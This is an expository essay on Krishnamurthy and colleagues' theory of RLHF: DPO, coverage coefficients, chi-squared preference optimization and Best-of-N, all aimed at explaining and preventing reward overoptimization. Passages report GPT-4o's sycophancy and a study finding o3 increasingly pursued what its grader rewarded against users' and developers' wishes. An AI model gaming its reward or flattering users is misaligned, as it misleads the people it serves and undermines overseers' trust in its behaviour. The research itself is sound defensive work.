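# Akshay Krishnamurthy on RLHF: coverage, exploration and reward overoptimization

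## How does Krishnamurthy frame the alignment of language models?

Akshay Krishnamurthy is a senior principal research manager at Microsoft Research in New York City. According to his profile there, his main interest is learning from feedback that the learner helps to collect, especially in reinforcement learning and contextual bandits. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for its actions. A contextual bandit is the simplest case, in which the program sees a situation, makes one choice and gets feedback only on that choice. Since 2024, Krishnamurthy and his co-authors, notably Dylan Foster and Audrey Huang, have applied this theory to language models and set out their views in joint technical papers. The abstract of his 2025 talk at the University of Pennsylvania, *The coverage principle in language models*, covers only the same technical questions and offers no evidence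 of his views on the wider risks of AI.

Krishnamurthy and his co-authors use "alignment" in a narrow sense. They assume that responses have a true quality that nobody can observe directly, and that the developer has only imperfect evidence about it. They ask how good a model one can learn from that evidence, and how the answer depends on which responses the starting model already produces.

### From comparisons to a trained model

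The usual way to fit a language model to people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The theory treats the model as a policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training starts from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a model that developers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The data consist of many comparisons in which the reference policy produces two responses to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one.

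To learn from them one needs an assumption about how annotators choose. Most of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a true reward $r^*$ and the annotator prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,a)}}{e^{r^*(x,a)} + e^{r^*(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference in reward matters. Equal rewards give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Developers then fit a reward model $\hat r$, an estimate of $r^*$, by looking for the function under which the annotators' recorded choices are most probable.

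In the last step a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), adjusts the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on the reference policy's responses and may be badly wrong about others.

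Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the problem above: the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

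$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So a policy implies a reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice, but two responses to the same prompt share the constant and it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that one can minimize directly on the comparisons. Write $\rho_w$ for the preferred response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and $\rho_l$ for the same ratio for the rejected response. The loss is then

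$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big)\big].$$

The same identity shows that a policy can move far from the reference policy despite the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If the reference policy gives a response once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model overrates it by one point while rating all other responses equally, the optimal policy would give that response 69% of the time.

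### Overoptimization

The theory is meant to explain overoptimization, or reward hacking, in which the policy's true quality falls while its score under the reward model keeps rising. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the task it trained on. An overoptimized model really has improved at the thing being scored, as Lambert points out in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF.

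Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labeled by the gold model. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell. For Best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, the curve had the form $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, which peaks at $d = a/2b$. They chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, and it also predicted results up to N = 60,000.

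Gao and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner on the same curve and did not measurably raise the gold score at a given distance, though they warned that this could depend on their training settings. They also showed that if the proxy equaled the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the noise would slow the improvement but never reverse it. The errors that make the true reward fall must therefore have some other structure.

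DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of $\beta$, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Performance again followed a hump-shaped curve. With a weak penalty, the models were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The largest model (6.9 billion parameters) showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the related methods, so the severity depends on the model and the loss.

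A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports results by Wolf and colleagues showing that retraining the reward model on fresh human judgments slows overoptimization, but each round gains less than the one before. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. Their theory puts the achievable gain at roughly $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed to the policy, and the peak gold scores did grow about as $\sqrt{\log M}$. This growth is very slow, since that 500-fold increase in comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, but the square root fitted the larger ones better, so I would trust the slow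 growth more than the exact curve.

### Missing information or wasted information

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, first circulated in 2024, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ask why the decline happens. One possibility is that the comparisons cover too few of the possible responses to provide the necessary information, in which case no algorithm could avoid the problem. The other is that the information is there but existing algorithms waste it. Drawing on earlier theory of learning from fixed data, they argue for the second explanation and propose a method with a different penalty, which they call chi-squared preference optimization.

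Both explanations are partly right. The upper bound of Aouad and colleagues applies to every way of using the comparisons, so it reflects a limit on the information they contain. But it only caps how much a policy can improve and doesn't force the policy to end up worse than it started. An algorithm that could identify where its estimates were unreliable could leave the policy unchanged. The decline, unlike the plateau, therefore looks like a fault of the algorithm.

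To make "where the estimates are unreliable" precise, the theory uses the coverage coefficient of a policy,

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of its probability divided by the reference policy's. Large values mean poor coverage. The reference policy itself has a coefficient of 1, the lowest possible. For a policy that always gives one particular response, the coefficient is one divided by that response's reference probability: 2 if the reference policy gives it half the time, 1,000 if the probability is 0.001.

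The coefficient limits how much a reward model's error can grow from familiar responses to new ones. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), a study of choosing among sampled responses, measures this error as $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared gap between $\hat r$ and $r^*$ on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on any other policy's responses is then at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi} \varepsilon^2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the error is at most 0.014 for a policy with a coefficient of 2 and at most 0.32 for one with a coefficient of 1,000. The error can reach this limit. If all of it falls on one response with reference probability 0.001, the reward model can be wrong about that response by 0.32 even though $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01.

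Guarantees for learning algorithms differ in which policies' coverage they depend on. Under single-policy coverage, the number of comparisons needed to match a chosen policy grows with that policy's own coefficient, while under all-policy coverage it grows with the largest coefficient among all the policies the learner might pick. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt well half the time and gives a particular nonsense string once in a million times. Always giving the good answer has a coefficient of 2, but an all-policy guarantee depends on the coefficient of a million for always giving the string, because the reward model might overrate the string and the algorithm would then learn to produce it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that, in a simplified case with linearly parameterized policies, PPO and DPO depend on all-policy coverage. A single-policy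 guarantee also ensures that the learned policy cannot end up much worse than the reference policy, because the reference policy has a coefficient of 1.

### Pessimism and optimism

Algorithms usually achieve single-policy guarantees through pessimism, which means judging each choice by the worst case consistent with the data. Suppose the data put the reward of response A between 0.65 and 0.75, and that of response B, which rarely appears in the data, between 0.3 and 1.3. B has the higher midpoint, so an algorithm that uses midpoints as its estimates picks B. A pessimistic algorithm compares the lower bounds, 0.65 and 0.3, and picks A.

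That is sensible when the feedback is offline, a fixed set of comparisons, because no later data will correct a mistake. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) studies online feedback. In each round, the current policy produces new responses, an annotator compares them, and the algorithm updates the policy on the enlarged dataset. Trying B is now useful because the comparison will show whether B is any good. Optimism, the principle of trying what looks best under the most favorable view that the data still allow, picks B for its 1.3. Exploratory Preference Optimization builds this principle into DPO. Offline methods remain tied to behavior that the initial model and the data already support.

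Coverage has since become a common theme of Krishnamurthy's work on language models, well beyond RLHF. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the word to mean the probability that a pre-trained model places on high-quality responses, and argue that coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training and Best-of-N to succeed. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) slightly complicate this account in *Select and Improve*. In small experiments on mathematical reasoning with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they found that reinforcement learning improves strategies as well as selecting among them.

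### What counts as an error

All of this concerns errors in estimating a true reward. The offline theory assumes that comparisons are generated from $r^*$ through the Bradley-Terry formula. Annotators may make random mistakes, which average out with enough data. But if they are systematically wrong about what is good, the theory cannot account for the error, because it defines the true reward by what they tend to prefer. More data and better coverage would then lead more reliably to the wrong model.

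This happened in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behavior when it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. According to *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture that accompanies the RLHF Book, people in A/B tests preferred the flawed model, while expert testers said it "felt off." The Best-of-N framework is somewhat more general, since its $r^*$ can stand for the correctness of a proof and its reward model can come from anywhere. In this framework, a biased reward model is one with a large $\varepsilon^2$, but the framework takes that number as given and offers no method for finding or reducing the bias.

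The theory also doesn't account for a model's reasons. It treats a policy as a list of probabilities, so two models that give the same responses equally often count as the same policy, whatever goes on inside them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that as OpenAI's o3 went through reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training, it increasingly chose what it believed its grader rewarded, even against the wishes of users or developers.

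## Can a different penalty stop overoptimization on fixed data?

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows too slowly as a policy moves away from the data. If a policy always gives one response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the reference policy gives that response only once in a million tries, the KL divergence is about 13.8. The penalty doubles, while the coverage coefficient grows 1,000-fold. The reward model's possible error grows with the square root of that coefficient, so it grows about 32-fold.

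Their remedy is to penalize the coverage coefficient itself, which amounts to using the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(C^{\pi} - 1\right).$$

### A one-line change to DPO

Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, charges a policy $\beta$ times the sum of the two divergences. Write $z$ for a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The best policy for this mixed penalty satisfies

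$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(z + \log z) + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

DPO uses the same identity with $\log z$ alone, so the new loss is the DPO loss with $\log z$ replaced by $z + \log z$.

The extra $z$ lowers the limit on how far a policy can move. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Probabilities add up to one under both policies, so at least one response has $z \le 1$, and for that response $z + \log z$ is at most 1. Any other response's reward is at most $R$ higher, which adds at most $R/\beta$ to $z + \log z$, so no response can have a $z$ above $1 + R/\beta$. With the KL penalty alone, the same argument gives a limit of $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limits are 11 and about 22,000. The KL-penalized policy would give the overrated one-in-10,000 response from the previous section 69% of the time, while a policy trained with the mixed penalty could give it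 at most 0.11% of the time. This pessimism also holds back rare responses that really are excellent.

The KL term has to stay because a chi-squared penalty alone can push the probability of a poor response to zero. Many different rewards then lead to the same probability, so DPO's shortcut, which requires recovering the reward from the policy, no longer works. The KL term keeps every probability positive because $\log z$ goes to minus infinity as $z$ approaches zero. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for any KL weight above zero and up to that of the chi-squared term. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which adds numerical ratings to the comparisons, also keeps the KL term in a variant with a chi-squared penalty.

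χPO also clips the difference between the two implied rewards in each comparison to between $-2R$ and $2R$. Without clipping, a single very large $z$ could imply a reward gap far beyond anything the true reward allows.

### The guarantee and its proof

The theorem assumes that the reference policy produced both responses in each of $n$ comparisons and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the set $\Pi$ of policies the training can reach includes the best policy for the mixed penalty under the true reward. Finally, no policy in $\Pi$ may imply rewards that differ by more than $V$ between two responses to the same prompt. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, for every comparison policy $\pi^*$,

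$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \beta\, C^{\pi^*} + \frac{V^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average true reward, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. The left side is therefore the regret. Only the coverage of $\pi^*$ appears on the right, so this is a single-policy guarantee. With the best $\beta$ for a given $\pi^*$, the square-root term determines the size of the bound, and the number of comparisons needed is proportional to $C^{\pi^*}$.

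The proof starts by treating the learned policy as a reward model, through the identity above. Fitting the comparisons makes this implied reward accurate on the reference policy's responses, with some small average squared error $\varepsilon^2$. On the learned policy's own responses the error can be as large as $\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\varepsilon^2}$. But the learned policy is also the best policy for its own implied reward minus the mixed penalty. Up to constants, the most it can gain from overrated responses is therefore

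$$\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\varepsilon^2} - \beta\, C^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

however large $C^{\hat\pi}$ is. A KL penalty would subtract only about $\beta \log C^{\hat\pi}$ from a policy that always gives one response, and a logarithm cannot cancel a square root.

Raising $\beta$ increases one of the last two terms of the theorem and decreases the other. The term $\beta C^{\pi^*}$ is bias, which arises because a heavy penalty makes the algorithm undervalue good policies that differ from the reference policy. The term with $\beta$ in the denominator is overoptimization, which grows as the penalty weakens.

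### A four-response example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with one prompt and four possible responses. With $n = 10$ comparisons, each of the two rare responses has a reference probability of 5%, so there is a 12% chance that neither appears in the data. Then the data cannot show which of them is excellent and which is worthless, and the learner may pick a reward model that ranks the worthless one higher. The resulting policies at $\beta = 0.1$ are as follows.

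| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Rare, worthless | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Common, worthless | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |

DPO raises the estimated reward from 0.30 to 0.97 while the true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. χPO raises the true reward to 0.36. But if the reward model had been right, the true reward would have been 0.97 with DPO and only 0.62 with χPO.

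DPO training can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, a known oddity that this example also reproduces. The data contain only the safe response and the common worthless one, and DPO makes both less likely.

Much of the contrast comes from giving both methods the same $\beta$. If each uses its own best value, DPO earns about 0.34 and χPO about 0.37. With one prompt, setting $\beta$ to $1/\log n$ makes DPO's regret against the safe response shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, like χPO's. To make DPO converge slowly for every choice of $\beta$, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which the safe response is better than the rest by only a small margin. A penalty heavy enough to protect DPO on the original prompt then stops it from making full use of that margin. DPO's regret therefore shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, which is exponentially slower than $1/\sqrt{n}$.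 The loss they can prove is small, however, at about 0.003 for a million comparisons, so the construction is more informative about rates of convergence than about the damage a developer would notice.

### Adding a supervised loss instead

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, had proposed another way to make DPO pessimistic. They look for the policy that does best against an adversary who picks a reward model that fits the comparisons well but rates the policy poorly. This problem is hard to solve directly, but if the order can be reversed so that the adversary moves first, it reduces to minimizing DPO's loss plus an ordinary supervised loss that rewards the policy for reproducing good responses, such as the preferred ones in the data.

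The dispute is about when it is valid to reverse the order. Liu and colleagues' proof requires the set of reward models to be convex (any weighted average of two models in the set is also in the set) or nearly convex. Huang and colleagues object that neural networks of a fixed design do not meet this condition, and show that the method can fail without it.

In the four-response example, only two reward models are available, one for each way of ranking the rare responses. The supervised loss is the same for both, so it doesn't favor either. If their average were also available, the supervised loss would favor it, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy would give the safe response 83% of the time. The counterexample refutes a guarantee for arbitrary sets of reward models. It is weaker evidence about large networks, which can represent many functions between any two.

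Liu and colleagues tested the supervised loss on two 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 preferred the resulting responses to DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, but with 150 prompts each, chance could explain either result. The loss had a clearer effect on the oddity described above, as the probability of preferred responses fell much less than under DPO.

### The summarization test

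Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries with about 93,000 training comparisons. They trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and asked GPT-4o to compare its summaries with those in the dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
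| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At their best settings, the two methods perform almost equally well, but χPO tolerates bad settings better. It still works with a penalty so weak that DPO collapses, and it degrades less with overtraining, though it still falls from 56.5% to 48.0% after four passes at the standard $\beta$. At the same $\beta$, χPO also has a stronger penalty than DPO, because it adds a further term to the full KL penalty. Its policies stayed much closer to the reference policy, and the experiment did not test DPO with a heavier penalty.

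The tested algorithm also differs from the one in the theorem. Large probability ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced $z + \log z$ with $z^{\alpha} + \gamma \log z$ and searched over a few values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. DPO did not get this extra tuning. Judging by their list of settings, $\alpha$ appears to have been 1/4 in five of the six cases. That penalty is stronger than KL but weaker than chi-squared, and its guarantee improves more slowly with the amount of data. The theorem also requires the comparisons to come from the reference policy, and they did not, since the dataset dates from 2020 and Pythia from 2023. In the preprint of February 2025, Huang and colleagues call χPO the first "practical" algorithm of its kind, but they are more modest in the conference version, where they call it "simple" and introduce it as a "theoretical algorithm."

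### Does the KL penalty have to go?

Separate support for the chi-squared divergence comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. They do not assume that anyone learned the reward model from comparisons. They assume only that its scores have a correlation $\kappa$ with the true reward on the reference policy's responses. Measure both rewards in standard deviations on those responses. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, their theorem then becomes

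$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\text{measured gain} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)(C^{\pi}-1)}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a policy with a coverage coefficient of 2 must raise its measured reward by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any real improvement. At a coefficient of 101, the threshold is 6 standard deviations. The theorem applies even when the reward model is wrong for reasons other than too little data, as long as the correlation holds.

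Their experiment only weakly supports the chi-squared penalty. They trained language models by reinforcement learning against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty and the best chi-squared penalty both prevented this drop, scoring 16.81 and 16.94. The difference between them is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

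Later theory suggests that a KL penalty can suffice if the reward estimates are made pessimistic. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves a single-policy guarantee for an algorithm with an ordinary KL penalty. Before optimizing, the algorithm lowers each estimated reward, by more where the data are less informative. It needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ samples to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, while the χPO theorem requires $1/\epsilon^2$.

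However, Zhao and colleagues' rate applies when policies are scored by true reward minus the KL penalty, while Huang and colleagues score them by true reward alone. For the penalized score, Zhao and colleagues also show that a class of stronger penalties, including chi-squared, needs neither the margin nor any coverage condition. Their results are therefore consistent with Huang and colleagues' claim that a KL penalty is not pessimistic by itself, but they weaken the claim that it must be replaced. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the $1/\epsilon$ rate to the KL divergence in the opposite direction, again with pessimistic algorithms.

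Huang and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute such a margin for a language model without departing from the theory, while Zhao and colleagues point to approximations for neural networks. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation with a method called PEPO, which keeps the KL penalty. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate parts, trains a DPO-style policy on each, and favors responses to which all of these policies give a reasonably high probability. Disagreement among the policies thus serves as a proxy for uncertainty.

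Barla and colleagues also independently tested χPO on larger models. They measured how often each method's responses beat the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, and took each method's best point in training.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

χPO clearly beat the supervised loss on Mistral and roughly tied with it on Llama. PEPO beat both, which suggests that a method can be pessimistic and effective without a chi-squared penalty. But this is a comparison by PEPO's inventors, on data that suit it. The responses came from a mixture of other models, including GPT-4, so χPO's guarantee did not apply. Barla and colleagues report that the gap narrowed in a small synthetic problem where the reference policy did generate the data. PEPO's own theorem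 covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, and its bound grows with the length of that list.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Developers often train on responses written by people or by other companies' models, in which case they cannot compute the probabilities the theorem requires. According to Barla and colleagues, proving a guarantee that covers both this case and general sets of policies is an open problem.

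Realizability is hard to check for a neural network, and the policy set is so large that the bound is useless as a numerical forecast. A naive count for a model with a billion 16-bit weights gives a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 11 billion, while the summarization test used 93,000 comparisons. The network's effective complexity may be far lower, but even so, the theorem can't predict a real model's error rate. It is better evidence about how regret depends on coverage.

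Choosing $\beta$ is also difficult because the best value depends on the coverage of the policy one hopes to match, which is unknown. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that value from the data. A choice that ignores coverage still gives a guarantee, but the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of $C^{\pi^*}$. For a policy with a coefficient of 100, that is 100 times as many comparisons as with the best $\beta$.

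The factor $e^{2R}$ can be even larger. To keep the same regret, the number of comparisons must grow with its square, $e^{4R}$, which is 55 for $R = 1$ and nearly 500 million for $R = 5$. This growth comes from the Bradley-Terry model. When one response is 5 points better, annotators pick the worse one only 0.7% of the time, so it takes many comparisons to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 6. Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence intrinsic to the model, while Barla and colleagues say only that it is conjectured to be unavoidable with offline data.

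The Bradley-Terry model also rules out cycles, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With cycles there is no true reward to maximize, so Huang and colleagues aim instead for a policy that does as well as possible against whichever policy beats it most often. They prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee in this setting. Their proof uses two cases that differ only in the annotators' preferences. In both, the reference policy covers an ideal policy well, giving each response at least half as often as the ideal policy does. But for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, in one of the two cases some other policy beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average.

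When preferences contain cycles, an ideal policy must hold up against every rival, including rivals whose responses the data do not cover. Part of the problem is therefore missing information, which no penalty can supply. Huang and colleagues still recover a weaker guarantee with a version of χPO that repeatedly plays against itself, using a preference model learned from the fixed data. The guarantee holds if, for every policy, the reference policy covers some rival that does nearly as well against that policy as the best rival would.

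## Does drawing more responses help when the reward model is imperfect?

A developer can use a reward model without any further training by sampling several responses to a prompt and choosing among them. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues ask how well any such method can do when the reward model makes errors. In their "sample-and-evaluate" framework, an algorithm can draw responses from the reference policy and obtain each one's probability and reward-model score. They measure the algorithm's computation by the number of responses it draws, $N$. As before, $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's responses, here for a single prompt.

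### A limit that more sampling cannot remove

Some regret is unavoidable in this framework. Take any reference policy, any algorithm, and any coverage coefficient $C$ from 16 up to the largest that any policy has. Huang and colleagues prove that there is then a true reward, and a reward model with error $\varepsilon^2$, such that some policy with a coefficient of at most $C$ beats the algorithm by at least

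$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a coefficient of 16 and a squared error of 0.01, the regret is at least 0.1, a tenth of the scale if rewards run from 0 to 1.

To see why, suppose the reference policy produces each of two kinds of response one time in 16, and that all its other responses are much worse. The reward model scores the two kinds equally, but it underrates one of them by 0.4. Its average squared error is $0.4^2/16 = 0.01$. The algorithm has no information about which kind is better, so in one of the two possible cases it loses at least 0.2 on average. More samples would only repeat the same scores. The theorem has a smaller constant than this example, but it holds for every reference policy. It describes the worst case, so a particular reward model with the same average error may cause a much smaller loss.

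### Best-of-N

As $N$ grows, Best-of-N becomes more likely to draw an excellent response, but also more likely to draw one that the reward model badly overrates, and Best-of-N will then choose the overrated one. Suppose the reward model overrates the response from the earlier example, which has a reference probability of 0.001, by 0.32. Ten draws include it 1% of the time, 1,000 draws 63% of the time, and 10,000 draws almost always.

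The main theorem on Best-of-N has one term for each effect. Let rewards lie between 0 and $R$, with $R \ge 1$ and $\varepsilon^2 \le 1$. For any comparison policy $\pi^*$, if $N$ is at least a sufficiently large constant times $C^{\pi^*}\log(R/\varepsilon)$, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_N) \lesssim R\,\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The second term follows from the coverage argument used for trained policies. Best-of-N returns one of the $N$ responses it draws, so its probability of returning any given response is at most $N$ times the reference policy's. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most $N$, and the reward model's average error on its output is at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$.

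The two terms balance when $N$ is about $(R\,C^{\pi^*}\log(R/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of order

$$\big(R\,C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2\log(R/\varepsilon)\big)^{1/3}.$$

If we ignore constants and logarithms and take $R = 1$, a coefficient of 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is lowest at about 160 draws, where it is 0.19. At 10,000 draws it reaches 1, the whole range of the reward.

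Huang and colleagues also show that this weakness is inherent to Best-of-N and not the result of a loose proof. For any given $N$, there are problems with good coverage on which the regret is at least about $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors. There are also problems on which it is at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the general lower bound shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Making the reward model's typical error 100 times smaller would thus lower the general bound 100-fold, but the $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ bound for Best-of-N only about 22-fold.

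Best-of-N does better under a stricter form of coverage, which limits the largest probability ratio between the comparison policy and the reference policy, not just the average. If the largest ratio is close to the average, a well-chosen $N$ nearly matches the general limit. This happens when answers are simply right or wrong. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time, a policy that gives only the reference policy's correct answers, in the same proportions, makes each of them five times as likely, so the average and largest ratios are both 5.

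### InferenceTimePessimism

Best-of-N has only one setting, so a developer cannot search more widely without also trusting extreme scores more. InferenceTimePessimism separates the two. It applies the chi-squared penalty from the previous section while choosing a response, and leaves the model's weights alone. For a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{\frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta},\, 0\right\},$$

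where the normalizing constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It also acts as a cutoff, since responses that score below $\lambda$ get no probability. Unlike χPO, the method needs no KL term, because it never has to recover rewards from a policy.

The algorithm approximates this policy in two steps:

1. It draws $N$ responses, scores them, and finds the $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max\{(\hat r - \lambda)/\beta, 0\}$ over the sample is 1. This takes little more than sorting the scores.
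2. It draws a fresh set of $N$ responses and goes through them in order, accepting each one that scores above $\lambda$ with probability $(\hat r - \lambda)/(R - \lambda)$. It returns the first response it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one further draw from the reference policy.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the reference policy produces responses with only three different scores. The table shows how often each method would return a response with each score, given enough draws to estimate $\lambda$ accurately.

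| Score | Reference policy | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 41.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 49% | 81.0% | 94.1% | 58.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 16.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A smaller $\beta$ makes the method greedier and lets its output move further from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, if the top-scoring response is worthless but the other scores are right, the method gets a reward of 0.56 and Best-of-1,000 gets almost none. If all the scores are right, the method gets 0.62 and Best-of-1,000 gets almost 1.

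At $\beta = 0.1$, the algorithm in this example examines about six responses on average before accepting one. Raising $N$ from 1,000 to a million would improve the estimate of $\lambda$ slightly and change little else. In general, $N$ has to be at least about $R/\beta$ times a logarithmic factor. With a KL penalty, which allows far larger probability ratios, the same procedure can take about $e^{R/\beta}$ draws.

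Once $N$ is that large, the regret satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2} + \beta\, C^{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

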